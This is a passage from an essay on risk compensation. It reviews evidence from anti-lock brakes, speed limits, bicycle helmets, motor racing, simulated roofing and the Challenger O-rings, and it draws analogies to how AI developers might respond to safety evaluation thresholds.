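
Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. If Elvik was right, they should lead to more offsetting than belts or airbags do, because they are meant to prevent accidents.

The Munich taxi study comes closest to a fair test. A taxi company fitted anti-lock brakes to some of its otherwise identical cars, and Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, reports that drivers were assigned to the two kinds of car at random. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference was not significant. According to Vrolix, their drivers went faster, cornered more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision.

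German engineers had forecast that anti-lock brakes on every car would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%. The taxi drivers' offset share was therefore about 100% when measured by the number of accidents. It may have been lower when measured by harm, since Evans says the crashes the brakes seem to have caused were milder than those they prevented, but Vrolix reports that another year of records showed no difference in severity. The comparison is also inexact because the forecast was for severe crashes in ordinary cars, which is not quite what the taxi study counted.

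In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed 213 taxis on the way to the airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others. At 80 km/h, that is about 13 metres less space. Airbags had no such effect, as Elvik would expect. Speeds did not differ either, possibly because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their speed. If so, Hedlund's condition of control would explain why drivers with anti-lock brakes followed more closely but did not go faster. However, drivers were not randomly assigned to taxis, so those who liked to follow closely may simply have had newer cars with anti-lock brakes.

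Ordinary American drivers behaved differently. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent instrumented cars to twelve long-distance commuters for two months. The anti-lock system worked normally for one month, and the researchers disabled it for the other by removing a fuse. They found no significant difference between the two months in speed, acceleration, following distance or overtaking. The sample was very small, although it was large enough to show that younger and older people drove differently. The researchers also describe a larger roadside study in Ohio, in which cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but not significantly so.

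Hedlund's condition of visibility probably explains much of the contrast. In a Canadian test-track experiment, the people who drove faster with anti-lock brakes had heard the benefits explained and had practised emergency stops. The American commuters had heard that the study was about recording equipment. In a national survey by the same American programme, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. Taxi drivers spend all day at the wheel and presumably find out what their brakes can do. They also have a stronger motive to drive faster, because saving time saves them money.

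Some of the shortfall in the benefit from anti-lock brakes has causes other than risk-taking. Evans compared seven General Motors models from 1991, which lacked the brakes, with the 1992 versions, which had them. On wet roads, the newer cars were 32% less likely to hit the car in front and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops quickly gives the driver behind less time to react, even if its own driver is just as careful as before. In one of the American programme's staged emergencies on a dry track, only about a third of drivers pressed the pedal hard enough to activate the system. An analyst who compared only the engineers' forecast with the final number of crashes would wrongly attribute both effects to drivers taking more risks.

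The same difficulty affects the best-known study of individual drivers. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed 1,307 people in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Earlier studies lacked data on who bought the safer cars. Winston and colleagues found that careful drivers were more likely to buy them, which would make the devices look more effective than they are. After allowing for this, they found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

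The data do not support so strong a conclusion. Airbags reduced the probability of an accident with an evident injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. In a footnote, Winston and colleagues compare this with an official prediction of up to 40%, which implies an offset share of 50%. But the main text gives the official prediction as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths, and against a prediction of 20% the offset share is zero. Sampling error adds even more uncertainty: the 95% confidence interval runs from a 69% fall in such accidents to a 29% rise. The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, and no measurements of speed.

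Two of the three researchers have since become much more sceptical of such work. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that police records can't be used to separate a device's effect from drivers' response to it, because the records leave out trips on which nothing happened. Experiments on tracks and in simulators remove the danger that drivers would normally weigh against speed. People who agree to have cameras in their cars may be unusually careful, or become so when watched. Maheshri and Winston have more confidence in state-level data, provided that laws change at different times in different states, though such data can answer only a few questions. By this standard, the belt studies are the strongest evidence here on the size of the offset, and the experiments mainly show that it can happen.

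### When drivers can see the margin

Some safety measures show people exactly how much room they have. Traffic engineers sometimes add a short period when all the lights at a junction are red, so that late cars can clear it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* reports that more drivers then enter on amber. They have learned that the cross traffic will not start at once, so they use the extra time. A development team does something similar if it treats a published safety margin as permission to go further.

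The article also describes a simulator experiment by Janssen and Thomas (1997) with three collision-avoidance systems. One projected the car's braking distance onto the windscreen as a red line. In fog, drivers with this display spent more time dangerously close to the car in front than drivers with no system. A second system made the accelerator stiffer when a collision was less than four seconds away, and drivers left more space without going faster. The third gave the same warning and added another whenever the gap fell below one second. This made it the most cautious of the three on paper, but drivers went faster and followed more closely than with the second system.

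The article's explanation is that having two different triggers made the system harder to understand. Drivers may also have stopped taking the warning seriously as it became more frequent, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Either way, adding a cautious trigger to a useful one made people less safe, so an evaluator should not assume that an extra alert is harmless.

Drivers of cars that steer and brake for themselves have a new safety margin to learn. In an older simulator study, *Behavioural adaptation to driving with an adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, people drove faster and left smaller minimum gaps when the car controlled its distance from traffic ahead. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, reported on people new to Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system that steers and controls speed but requires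 the driver to keep watching the road. These drivers learned the timing of its attention reminders, went on doing other things, and responded just soon enough to stop the warnings from escalating.

A driver who does this meets the test without giving the attention the test is meant to ensure. This does not mean that the technology makes driving more dangerous overall. Maheshri and Winston cite their 2025 work with Yu as credible evidence that even low levels of automated safety technology can reduce accidents and deaths. If that is right, drivers offset less than the whole benefit. The attention and crash figures can't be combined to calculate what share they offset, because they come from different systems.

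### Limits that drivers think are too low

Dutch researchers call a speed limit credible if drivers think it suits the road. Goldenbeld and van Schagen (2007), in *The Credibility of Speed Limits on 80 km/h Rural Roads*, showed several hundred drivers photographs of roads that all had the same limit. They asked the drivers how fast they would like to go on each road and what limit they thought would be safe. The answers varied considerably from road to road, depending partly on bends and on how far ahead the driver could see.

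Whether a speed limit seems overcautious therefore depends on which dangers people can see. On a straight, open road, a limit of 80 seems overcautious even if the engineers chose it because tractors pull out of hidden farm entrances. The study measured what people said they would do, so it can't show how much faster they actually drove.

*Effects of Raising and Lowering Speed Limits on Selected Roadway Sections* (Parker, 1997), a study for the US Federal Highway Administration, measured speeds at 100 sites in 22 states before and after the authorities changed the limit, along with comparison sites where they had not. Lowering limits by as much as 20 mph or raising them by as much as 15 mph had little effect on speeds. Most of the limits were already below the average speed of traffic, and lowering them further mainly increased the number of drivers breaking them.

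If a limit falls by 10 mph and traffic slows by only 1 mph, the offset share is 90%, measured in speed. All four of Hedlund's conditions hold, since drivers can see the sign, it would slow them down, they want to arrive sooner, and the police rarely stop them. But these drivers have kept close to the speed they had already chosen, rather than becoming more reckless in response to the new limit, so the limit added little margin in practice. A strict evaluation that nobody enforces could fail in the same way, without any visible change in the developer's behaviour.

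Parker's results don't show that speed limits never matter. In Cohen and Einav's data, where states allowed 70 mph or more, deaths per mile driven were about 9% higher among car occupants and about 19% higher among people outside cars. Cohen and Einav were studying seat belts and included speed limits only as a control, so this is not a careful test of limits. Still, statewide limits on fast roads may affect drivers differently from a new sign on a short stretch of road where people already follow their own judgement.

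Drivers learn to correct for caution in the advisory speeds posted on bends. In the United States, these signs recommend a speed but usually have no legal force of their own. Engineers traditionally drove round the bend with a ball-bank indicator, a curved glass tube in which a ball moves as the car corners, and chose the speed at which the ball reached a set angle. The angles they used dated from the 1930s and were based on what passengers found comfortable in the cars of that time. As cars and tyres improved, drivers discovered that they could take most bends well above the recommended speed.

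In 2009 the federal manual on traffic signs adopted an angle of 12 degrees for speeds of 35 mph and above, where engineers had commonly used 10. Many bends then qualified for a higher advisory speed. This recalibration makes the signs more useful only if drivers also drop their old correction. A driver who always took a bend marked 35 at 45, and who still adds 10 after the sign is changed to 40, will enter it at 50. The danger is greatest while old and new signs are both in use, because drivers can't tell which correction applies. Evaluators who make a test less conservative face the same problem unless they tell developers what has changed.

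### Letting drivers set the limit

American engineers have long tried to make speed limits believable by basing them on how fast people already drive. They measure speeds in free-flowing traffic and set the limit near the 85th percentile, the speed that 85% of vehicles do not exceed, usually in steps of 5 mph. The reasoning is that most drivers are sensible and can judge a road, so a limit far below the speed they choose turns careful drivers into offenders and teaches them to ignore signs. Parker's finding that lower limits mostly produced more violations supports this reasoning.

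The objection to the rule is that drivers can raise the limit by speeding. Suppose the limit is 50 mph and the 85th percentile speed is 56, so engineers raise the limit to 55. If drivers are used to going 6 mph over the limit, the 85th percentile rises to 61 and the next survey justifies a limit of 60, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger. The National Transportation Safety Board warned of this cycle in *Reducing Speeding-Related Crashes Involving Passenger Vehicles* (2017) and found no strong evidence that the 85th percentile is the safest speed on all types of road.

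The cycle happens only if drivers respond to the posted limit. If they choose a speed by looking at the road, as Parker's measurements suggest, the limit rises once and speeds stay where they were, but if they add a fixed amount to the posted limit, the limit keeps rising. The evidence is too mixed to establish which is more common, and this probably differs between a winding country road and a motorway.

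The 85th percentile rule is easier to defend where drivers get quick feedback. Someone who takes a bend too fast feels the car slide and slows down next time, so experienced drivers' speeds are useful evidence of how fast the bend can be taken safely. They are much weaker evidence of the chance that a child will run into the road, because most drivers never find out how close they came to hitting one. A developer that raised an alert threshold because its last five models had all exceeded it without incident would be applying the rule to a danger that, like the child, gives little feedback.

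## Checking it against sports equipment and construction work

Road studies rarely compare the same person with and without a safety device, and people who buy safer cars differ from those who don't. Comparisons are cleaner in sport, where a researcher can time the same cyclist on the same hill with and without a helmet, and a racing series can make every competitor adopt a new device at once. Building sites are harder to observe, so some researchers have studied people on virtual roofs instead. Nearly all of this evidence again concerns people who feel protected.

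### Bicycle helmets

Opponents of helmet laws have long argued that cyclists in helmets ride more dangerously and so lose the benefit. In *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019), Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues searched five research databases and found 23 studies with data on the question. They counted 18 that did not support the argument, three with mixed results and two that supported it. In ten of the 23, helmet wearers behaved more safely than non-wearers.

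Most of these studies could not have detected risk compensation, so the count is less decisive than it looks. Eight were surveys and eight used crash records, so they compared people who choose to wear a helmet with people who choose not to. In San Francisco, for example, 37% of helmeted cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles were at fault, against 55% of those without helmets, but this may only mean that careful people wear helmets. Suppose wearers would take 30% fewer risks than other cyclists if both rode bareheaded, and that wearing a helmet makes them take 10% more. They would still take 23% fewer risks than the others, and a survey would seem to refute compensation. One of the ten studies that found safer behaviour among wearers was based on schoolchildren's answers to questions about smoking, drinking, truancy and bullying, not about cycling.

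A change in the law allows a better comparison. When New South Wales made helmets compulsory, their use among cyclists aged 16 and over rose from 25% to 77%. In a 1991 report, observers found that slightly more cyclists obeyed the traffic rules than before. Esmaeilikia and colleagues left this report out of their count because it had not been peer reviewed. Still, its finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that helmets make cyclists ride much less carefully, since about half of all adult cyclists had just started wearing one. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed if some of the less law-abiding cyclists gave up cycling. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier reviews, notes that cycling may decline after such a law, though not necessarily for long.

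Only three of the 23 studies, all done in Norway, observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, had 35 volunteers ride 0.4 km downhill, once with a helmet and once without. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it and said the ride felt riskier. The others rode at the same speed both times. Heart rate variability, which the researchers had hoped would be an objective sign of perceived risk, did not change in either group.

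Phillips and colleagues thought the results fitted the idea that regular wearers feel safer in a helmet and compensate by riding faster. Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted the study as evidence against compensation. By their definition, compensation occurs only if someone who normally rides without a helmet takes more risk after putting one on, so slowing down after taking a helmet off does not qualify. They classified a 2013 experiment by Fyhri and Phillips, which found similar results with 27 cyclists, in the same way. If both experiments counted as support, the tally would be 16 against, three mixed and four in favour. Most studies would still be against compensation, but two of the three best-designed ones would support it.

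The Norwegian experiments fit both explanations. Regular wearers may have sped up gradually in the months after they bought their first helmet, as they got used to feeling protected. Or they may always have ridden at that speed, and now feel uneasy without the helmet they are used to. Only a study that followed new wearers for months could show which explanation is right.

Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues (2016) ran a much shorter trial in *Still no risk compensation for bicycle helmets*. They timed 31 people who did not routinely wear helmets on a 2.4 km descent with and without one. The cyclists then spent one and a half to two hours getting used to the helmet, partly by riding a set route in it, and repeated the descent. Their speeds with and without the helmet still differed by only 0.32 km/h (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 1.5 km/h). But two hours is hardly long enough to form a habit.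 If compensation builds up over months, a short trial of any new safeguard will miss it, including a development team's first week with a new evaluation.

In a Bordeaux study, new helmet wearers seemed to speed up. Researchers lent bicycles to 1,798 people, gave some of them free helmets and filmed the riders at five places in the city. Men averaged 19.2 km/h with a helmet and 16.8 km/h without, while women rode at about the same speed either way. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) object in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* that nobody had measured these cyclists' speeds before they received the helmets. Perhaps faster men were more likely to accept a helmet, or men wore one for long weekend rides and left it at home when they cycled slowly to work. Only 5.1% of the observations of men, about 60 rides, involved a helmet, so a few fast cyclists could account for the whole difference.

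German data support this objection. Schleinitz et al. (2018), in *Risk compensation?*, cite earlier evidence that people wear a helmet because they expect to ride fast. They recorded 3,416 trips by 76 cyclists over four weeks. Trips with a helmet were faster but also longer, and the helmet made no difference to speed once the researchers controlled for trip length and other factors.

Radun and colleagues found 20 publications that cited the Bordeaux study, and 15 of them treated it as evidence of risk compensation despite its weakness. Two of the critics had made the same mistake in an earlier report. More recently, a survey cited in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* found that cyclists who always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who did not wear one. Here too, the risk may have led to the helmet use, because people who ride in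 heavy traffic have more reason to wear a helmet.

Together, the cycling studies give little reason to expect that someone who puts on a helmet will immediately ride faster. They provide much less evidence about what happens after a year.

### Drivers who see a helmet

A helmet may also affect how other people treat the wearer. Walker (2007), in *Drivers overtaking bicyclists*, tested this by riding 320 km in Salisbury and Bristol, with and without a helmet, on a bicycle with a hidden distance sensor. It recorded 2,355 overtaking vehicles, which passed about 8.5 cm closer on average when Walker wore the helmet. Walker suggested that drivers use a cyclist's appearance to judge how predictably the cyclist will behave, and earlier research had found that many drivers consider cyclists in helmets more sensible. A bus and a lorry hit Walker during the study, both times with the helmet on, but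 two collisions are too few to draw conclusions from.

Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed the data. The difference shrank to 5.8 cm after they allowed for vehicle size, the city and the cyclist's distance from the kerb. Passes closer than one metre, a commonly recommended minimum, made up 5.2% of passes with the helmet and 4.1% without, but this difference was not statistically significant.

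Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that dividing passes into "close" and "not close" throws away most of the information, and that moving the dividing line slightly would reverse the conclusion. Olivier and Walter had found a significant effect with the line at 1.5 metres. Even at one metre, their 95% confidence interval for the odds of a close pass ran from 24% lower with a helmet to 68% higher, so the data can't show that close passes were equally common with and without a helmet.

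Both sides therefore agree that drivers came a little closer on average, but disagree about whether it matters. Olivier and Walter found that the difference was clearest among vehicles that left more than two metres, where a few centimetres matter little to the cyclist. But only 13 vehicles passed within 75 cm, so a study of this size could easily miss a change in how often near misses happen.

The design is a bigger problem than the statistics. In *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, Radun and Lajunen note that Walker was the only cyclist and knew the hypothesis. Walker might have unintentionally looked over one shoulder more often when riding without a helmet, which would have prompted drivers to leave more room. Radun later reported in a blog post for the University of Helsinki knowing of no study that had repeated the result in another setting or country.

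If the effect is real, people can offset a safeguard meant for others. A company that buys a model from a developer known for strict testing might do less testing of its own, much as a driver might leave less room for a cyclist who looks careful. An evaluator who studied only the developer would not notice that the company was testing less.

### A helmet in a gambling game

Drivers can see that a helmet protects a cyclist, but Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, reported that a helmet affected wearers who had no reason to think about protection. They told 80 participants they were in an eye-tracking study, then randomly assigned 39 to wear the tracker on a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear it on a baseball cap. The tracker recorded nothing in either group.

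The participants played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and earned imaginary money. The balloon could burst on any press up to the 128th, and if it did, the player lost the money from that round. People in helmets averaged 40 presses on the balloons that didn't burst, compared with 31 for people in caps. The helmet wearers also scored higher on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, the appetite for thrills and new experiences.

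Both groups were probably too cautious in this game, and the people in helmets came closer to the best strategy. If the balloon is equally likely to burst at every point, a player who always stops after *n* presses earns an average of *n* × (128 − *n*)/128, which is highest at 64 presses. Someone who always stopped at 40 would earn about 17% more than someone who always stopped at 31. The result would therefore be some evidence that feeling safe makes people bolder, but not that it makes them reckless.

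Even the weaker claim is doubtful. Radun and Lajunen object that the experimenters knew each participant's group and spent time adjusting the equipment, so they may have conveyed what they expected. Gamble and Walker did not say where they recruited their participants. If these were students at Walker's university, they may have known about his well-publicised helmet research and guessed the study's purpose. Oddly, the helmet also had a larger effect on sensation seeking, which psychologists usually regard as a stable personality trait, than on the game.

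*Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control* (Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with 40 people and a different game. Players chose between a gamble that paid either 11 cents or nothing and a less risky one with the same average payout. People in helmets were not generally more willing to gamble, and they scored almost the same on sensation-seeking as people without helmets (22.5 and 22.1 out of 40). But they chose the riskier option about half the time, however safe the alternative was. They also showed weaker brain activity of a kind that the researchers associate with self-control.

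The experiment does not clearly refute Gamble and Walker's result, because with only 20 people in each group, it had slightly less than an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they found in their game. But their result is too fragile to overturn Hedlund's rule that people don't compensate for a measure they haven't noticed.

### Motor racing

The strongest evidence of offsetting in sport comes from people with a lot to gain from taking risks. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) explains why NASCAR, the American stock car racing organisation, suits this research. The cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled, and races seldom take place in the wet. The rules also dictate the safety equipment, so cautious drivers can't choose more of it than reckless ones, as they could in the studies of airbags and helmets.

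In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) analysed NASCAR races and accidents from 1972 to 1993 and found that drivers became more reckless and had more accidents as their cars became safer. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel said they could observe "the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather conditions".

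The headline of that article is wrong, at least if "backfires" means that more people get hurt. Jayski's *Study* (2007), a summary on a racing news site, reports that total injuries fell despite the extra accidents. Suppose a new car halves the chance of injury in a crash, and drivers respond by crashing 20% more often. Spectators would see more crashes, but injuries would fall from 100 to 60. They would have fallen to 50 if drivers hadn't changed their behavior, so the extra crashes cancel 10 of the 50 injuries the car would have prevented, an offset share of 20%.

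Later NASCAR research also points to a partial offset. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) describes work by Andrew Maness on 662 races between 1994 and 2013. When drivers' safety improved by 10%, their recklessness rose by up to 3.8%. If that means a 10% lower chance of injury in each crash and 3.8% more crashes, the extra crashes cancelled at most about a third of the benefit. Three major changes (a head-and-neck restraint, energy-absorbing walls and a redesigned car) together increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%.

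The extra crashes can harm people other than the drivers. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied what happened after NASCAR made head restraints compulsory. There were more accidents on the track, and the risk increased for spectators and for pit crews, who service the cars during a race. Head restraints don't protect these people, so even if riskier driving cancelled only a third of the drivers' safety gain, everyone near the track could be left with only the added risk. The seat belt studies looked for the same harm among pedestrians and found little or none.

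*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers offset about 100% of the benefit of safety changes between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimated response was stronger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance of dying in a crash. This runs against Elvik's prediction that people respond more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that make them less severe. But Elvik was writing about ordinary motorists, most of whom seldom think about how a crash would injure them. Racing drivers in the 1960s had seen colleagues die, and would have noticed at once if crashes became easier to survive.

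The main difference between racing and everyday cycling or driving is that a little extra speed is worth much more in a race. A commuter who covers 5 km at 18 km/h instead of 17 saves one minute. In a 500-mile race at an average of 150 mph, a driver who goes 0.1% faster finishes 12 seconds sooner, which can decide who wins. Racing drivers are therefore far below the point at which more risk stops being useful. New equipment also reaches every competitor at the same time, so each driver has to expect the others to drive more boldly.

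Racing drivers meet all four of Hedlund's conditions more clearly than most road users do. They know what equipment they have, it affects their chance of survival, they have a strong motive to go faster, and they decide from moment to moment how closely to follow and when to overtake. An AI developer that can take customers from its rivals with a slightly better model has a similar motive, but is not always as free to act on it.

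However, crashes can increase without drivers becoming bolder. A rule that slows the fastest cars may bunch the field together, and one small error in a tight pack can then wreck ten cars. Complaints from inside the sport don't settle the question either. Econlib quotes Geoff Smith, the president of Roush Racing, who blamed "undeserved complacency" after others had wrecked the team's cars three times in one season. Smith may have been right, but he wasn't a neutral observer after those losses. The main evidence for offsetting in racing is that several datasets, from two kinds of racing and different periods, support the same conclusion.

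### Roofers with more protection

Construction workers keep getting hurt despite training and protective equipment. *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies* (2020), a Virginia Tech dissertation, proposes that safety measures may achieve less than expected partly because workers compensate by taking more risks. Hasanzadeh, de la Garza and Geller tested the idea on a simulated roof, where participants wore virtual reality headsets and worked among physical objects that matched what they saw. The researchers varied the number and type of safety measures and tracked each person's head and ankles.

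Roofing Contractor's *Roofers Take More Risks When Using Additional Safety Gear* reports that risk-taking rose by up to 55% among students standing in for unskilled roofers when they had more protection. They stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent more time where they could have fallen.

An increase of 55% cancels less of the benefit when the protection is better. Suppose the number of falls also rises by 55%. A rope that prevents 90% of injuries from falls would reduce them from 100 to 10 if falls stayed constant. With the extra falls there are 15.5, so the offset share is only 6%. A measure that prevents 30% of injuries would reduce them to 70, but the extra falls bring them to 108.5. The offset share is then 128%, and workers are worse off than with no protection. To break even, a measure must prevent about 35% of injuries.

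Nobody knows whether falls would rise in step with these behaviours. Someone who leans over the edge with a taut rope may be at no greater risk than someone kneeling a metre back without a rope. The 55% figure is also the upper end of what the researchers found, so it is a poor estimate of the typical response.

In Purdue University's *With so much safety training, hazard abatement and personal protective equipment*, de la Garza explains the results with Wilde's theory, saying that people who feel safer tend to return to the level of risk they find comfortable. But the students' movements show only that they gave up some of the added safety, which fits Peltzman's theory equally well.

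The response also varied from person to person. Hasanzadeh, de la Garza and Geller linked risk-taking on the roof to sensation seeking, which Gamble and Walker had measured with a questionnaire. A site manager who relied on the average would probably underestimate the danger to the strongest sensation seekers and overestimate it for everyone else.

The numbers may not apply to real roofs, because students who step off a virtual edge know they will land on the laboratory floor. They may also lean out from curiosity, especially if they are wearing a harness and want to test it. Professional roofers have work habits and colleagues who have fallen. This experience might make them more careful than students, but deadlines give them a reason to use any extra freedom that a rope allows. The experiment can't show which matters more, so it is best read only as evidence that additional protection can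 change how people move near an edge.

### Rules that people resent

In *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh also discuss people who find a rule excessive. They argue that rules from above can make people feel they have lost a freedom, and that some then deliberately break the rule to regain that freedom. If people feel they have a say, they expect less compensation and more safe behaviour in other areas.

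This comes closer to the problem of an overcautious evaluation than any of the experiments with helmets or harnesses. An engineer who resents a threshold may look for ways around it even if the model is no safer than before. An engineer who merely thinks that danger begins at 95 might accept a limit of 80 after seeing good evidence for it, but one who is angry about having had no say might not.

However, the roofing experiment tested the effect of extra protection, not resentment, so it doesn't support this argument. One of the researchers' examples also counts against them. They suggest that the drawbacks of "Click It or Ticket", an American campaign to enforce seat belt laws, might cancel its safety gains. But the road studies found that the more strictly enforced belt laws saved lives. Some drivers may well have resented the laws, but too few drove dangerously in response to cancel the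 benefit.

Another of their examples, in *Because It Can Help Us Maintain Safer Workplaces* (2023), is that some parents take less care with childproof medicine bottles, which are hard to open. An observer could easily confuse resentment of the cap with feeling protected by it. A parent who leaves a closed bottle within a child's reach trusts the cap too much, while one who leaves the cap off because it is a nuisance may not have thought about safety at all. More children could get hold of medicine in both cases, but a warning that caps are not perfect would help only in the first, and an easier cap only in the second.

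The table gives the belief that each kind of study tested.

| Setting | Belief tested | Measured response | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists new to helmets | "I am protected" | No clear change in speed | Moderate for the first few hours, weak after that |
| Regular wearers without a helmet | "I have lost my protection" | Slower riding | Moderate, but the cause is unclear |
| Drivers passing a cyclist in a helmet | "That cyclist is predictable" | About 6 to 9 cm closer | Weak: one cyclist, who knew the hypothesis |
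| Gambling in a helmet | None that participants were aware of | More risk in one game, no general increase in another | Weak |
| NASCAR | "I am protected" | More crashes but fewer injuries | Fairly strong |
| Formula One, 1963–1973 | "I am protected" | No change in driver casualties | Moderate |
| Simulated roofing | "I am protected" | Up to 55% more risk-taking | Weak for real building sites |
| Safety rules imposed from above | "This rule is excessive" | None measured | Argument only |

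## Whether findings about individuals apply to companies

Studies of drivers, cyclists and roofers may be a poor guide to what a company does with a safety margin. The executives who approve a risky product are usually in no danger of being hurt by it, unlike a racing driver who follows another car too closely.

Suppose releasing a model early is worth $10 million to its developer and adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so the release is a bad bargain for society. But a developer worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 million. It expects to gain from the release even if it fully accepts the evaluator's estimate of the risk.

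This makes a company more willing than a driver to take risks, but it doesn't mean that the company will offset more of a safety improvement by taking extra risks. By Peltzman's reasoning, a company that bears little of the harm from its risks has little reason to change its behavior when a safety device reduces that harm. But a company that finds a limit too strict is holding back only because of the limit, and it has less to fear from exceeding it if other people would bear most of the harm.

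Caution also costs a company more than it costs most drivers, because a rival that doesn't wait may take its customers.

Drivers decide alone and within seconds, whereas in a company, engineers take measurements, managers summarise them and a committee approves the result. The committee can overrule one reckless engineer, but it can also accept a risk that no member would accept alone, because each assumes someone else has checked it.

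Companies also put their safety margins in writing, so a developer can dispute an alert threshold line by line, which a driver cannot do with a braking distance. Such disputes can make the threshold more accurate, as they mostly did among American nuclear engineers, or they can produce only reasons for going ahead, as they did among managers of the Space Shuttle programme.

### The Space Shuttle's safety factor of three

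Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings, but on the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, recounts how NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, reacted to such damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable. In January 1986 a joint failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

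By 1984 Thiokol had calculated that gas could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Managers relied on that difference to approve flights, although a 6% error in the calculation would have eliminated it. Before *Challenger*'s last flight they claimed a larger margin, "a safety factor of three", because gas on an earlier flight had burned through a third of a ring's radius and, in an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep.

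The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, thought this misused the term. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares the O-ring to a bridge. An engineer may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, in case a lorry is heavier or a beam weaker than planned. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its design has failed. Nobody had designed the O-rings to burn. Any burning meant that the engineers didn't understand the joint, so they couldn't rule out a burn three times as deep on the next flight.

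An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose evaluators estimate that danger begins at a score of 80, and their estimate depends on the expectation that a model scoring below 60 will give an attacker no help. Then a model that scores 50 gives some help. The developer might argue that this was only a third of the help an attacker needs, so a safety factor of three remains. But the expectation behind the estimate was wrong, so the evaluators no longer know how large the margin is.

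A written safety factor can also shrink while people still call it conservative. For the Shuttle's main engines, the original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the time being certified. Feynman describes how NASA began applying the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds. A factor of two would have put the limit at about 690 seconds. Defenders of the limit called it conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that was 1,900. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

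Some managers also thought an official safety judgement was too pessimistic. Each booster joint had a second O-ring as a backup. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the second ring might not seal once pressure had bent the joint, and reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. NASA's rules required such a system to survive one failure, so managers waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several of them later told the Presidential Commission that they had expected the second ring to work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. They treated the new classification as a worst case and kept flying as if the joint had a dependable backup.

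This is an example of perceived conservatism, and it removed most of the protection the stricter classification should have given. The managers gave their explanation after the accident, when they had reason to present their decision as an honest misjudgement. But NASA and Thiokol documents still listed the joint as having a backup long after the change, which suggests that many people there did believe it had one.

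### How damage became normal

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find in the archives that managers had broken the rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure. She called what had gone wrong "normalization of deviance."

According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, a flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. When damage became frequent, they came to see it as normal behavior for the machine. NASA's Flight Readiness Review was a formal, adversarial process that should have challenged this belief. But the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for data and analysis, so each level of review passed on the conclusion of the level below. Staff who had followed every rule felt that they had done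 all they could for safety.

Feynman reports that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which did very little to show which group was right, though it seemed to support the managers. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were.

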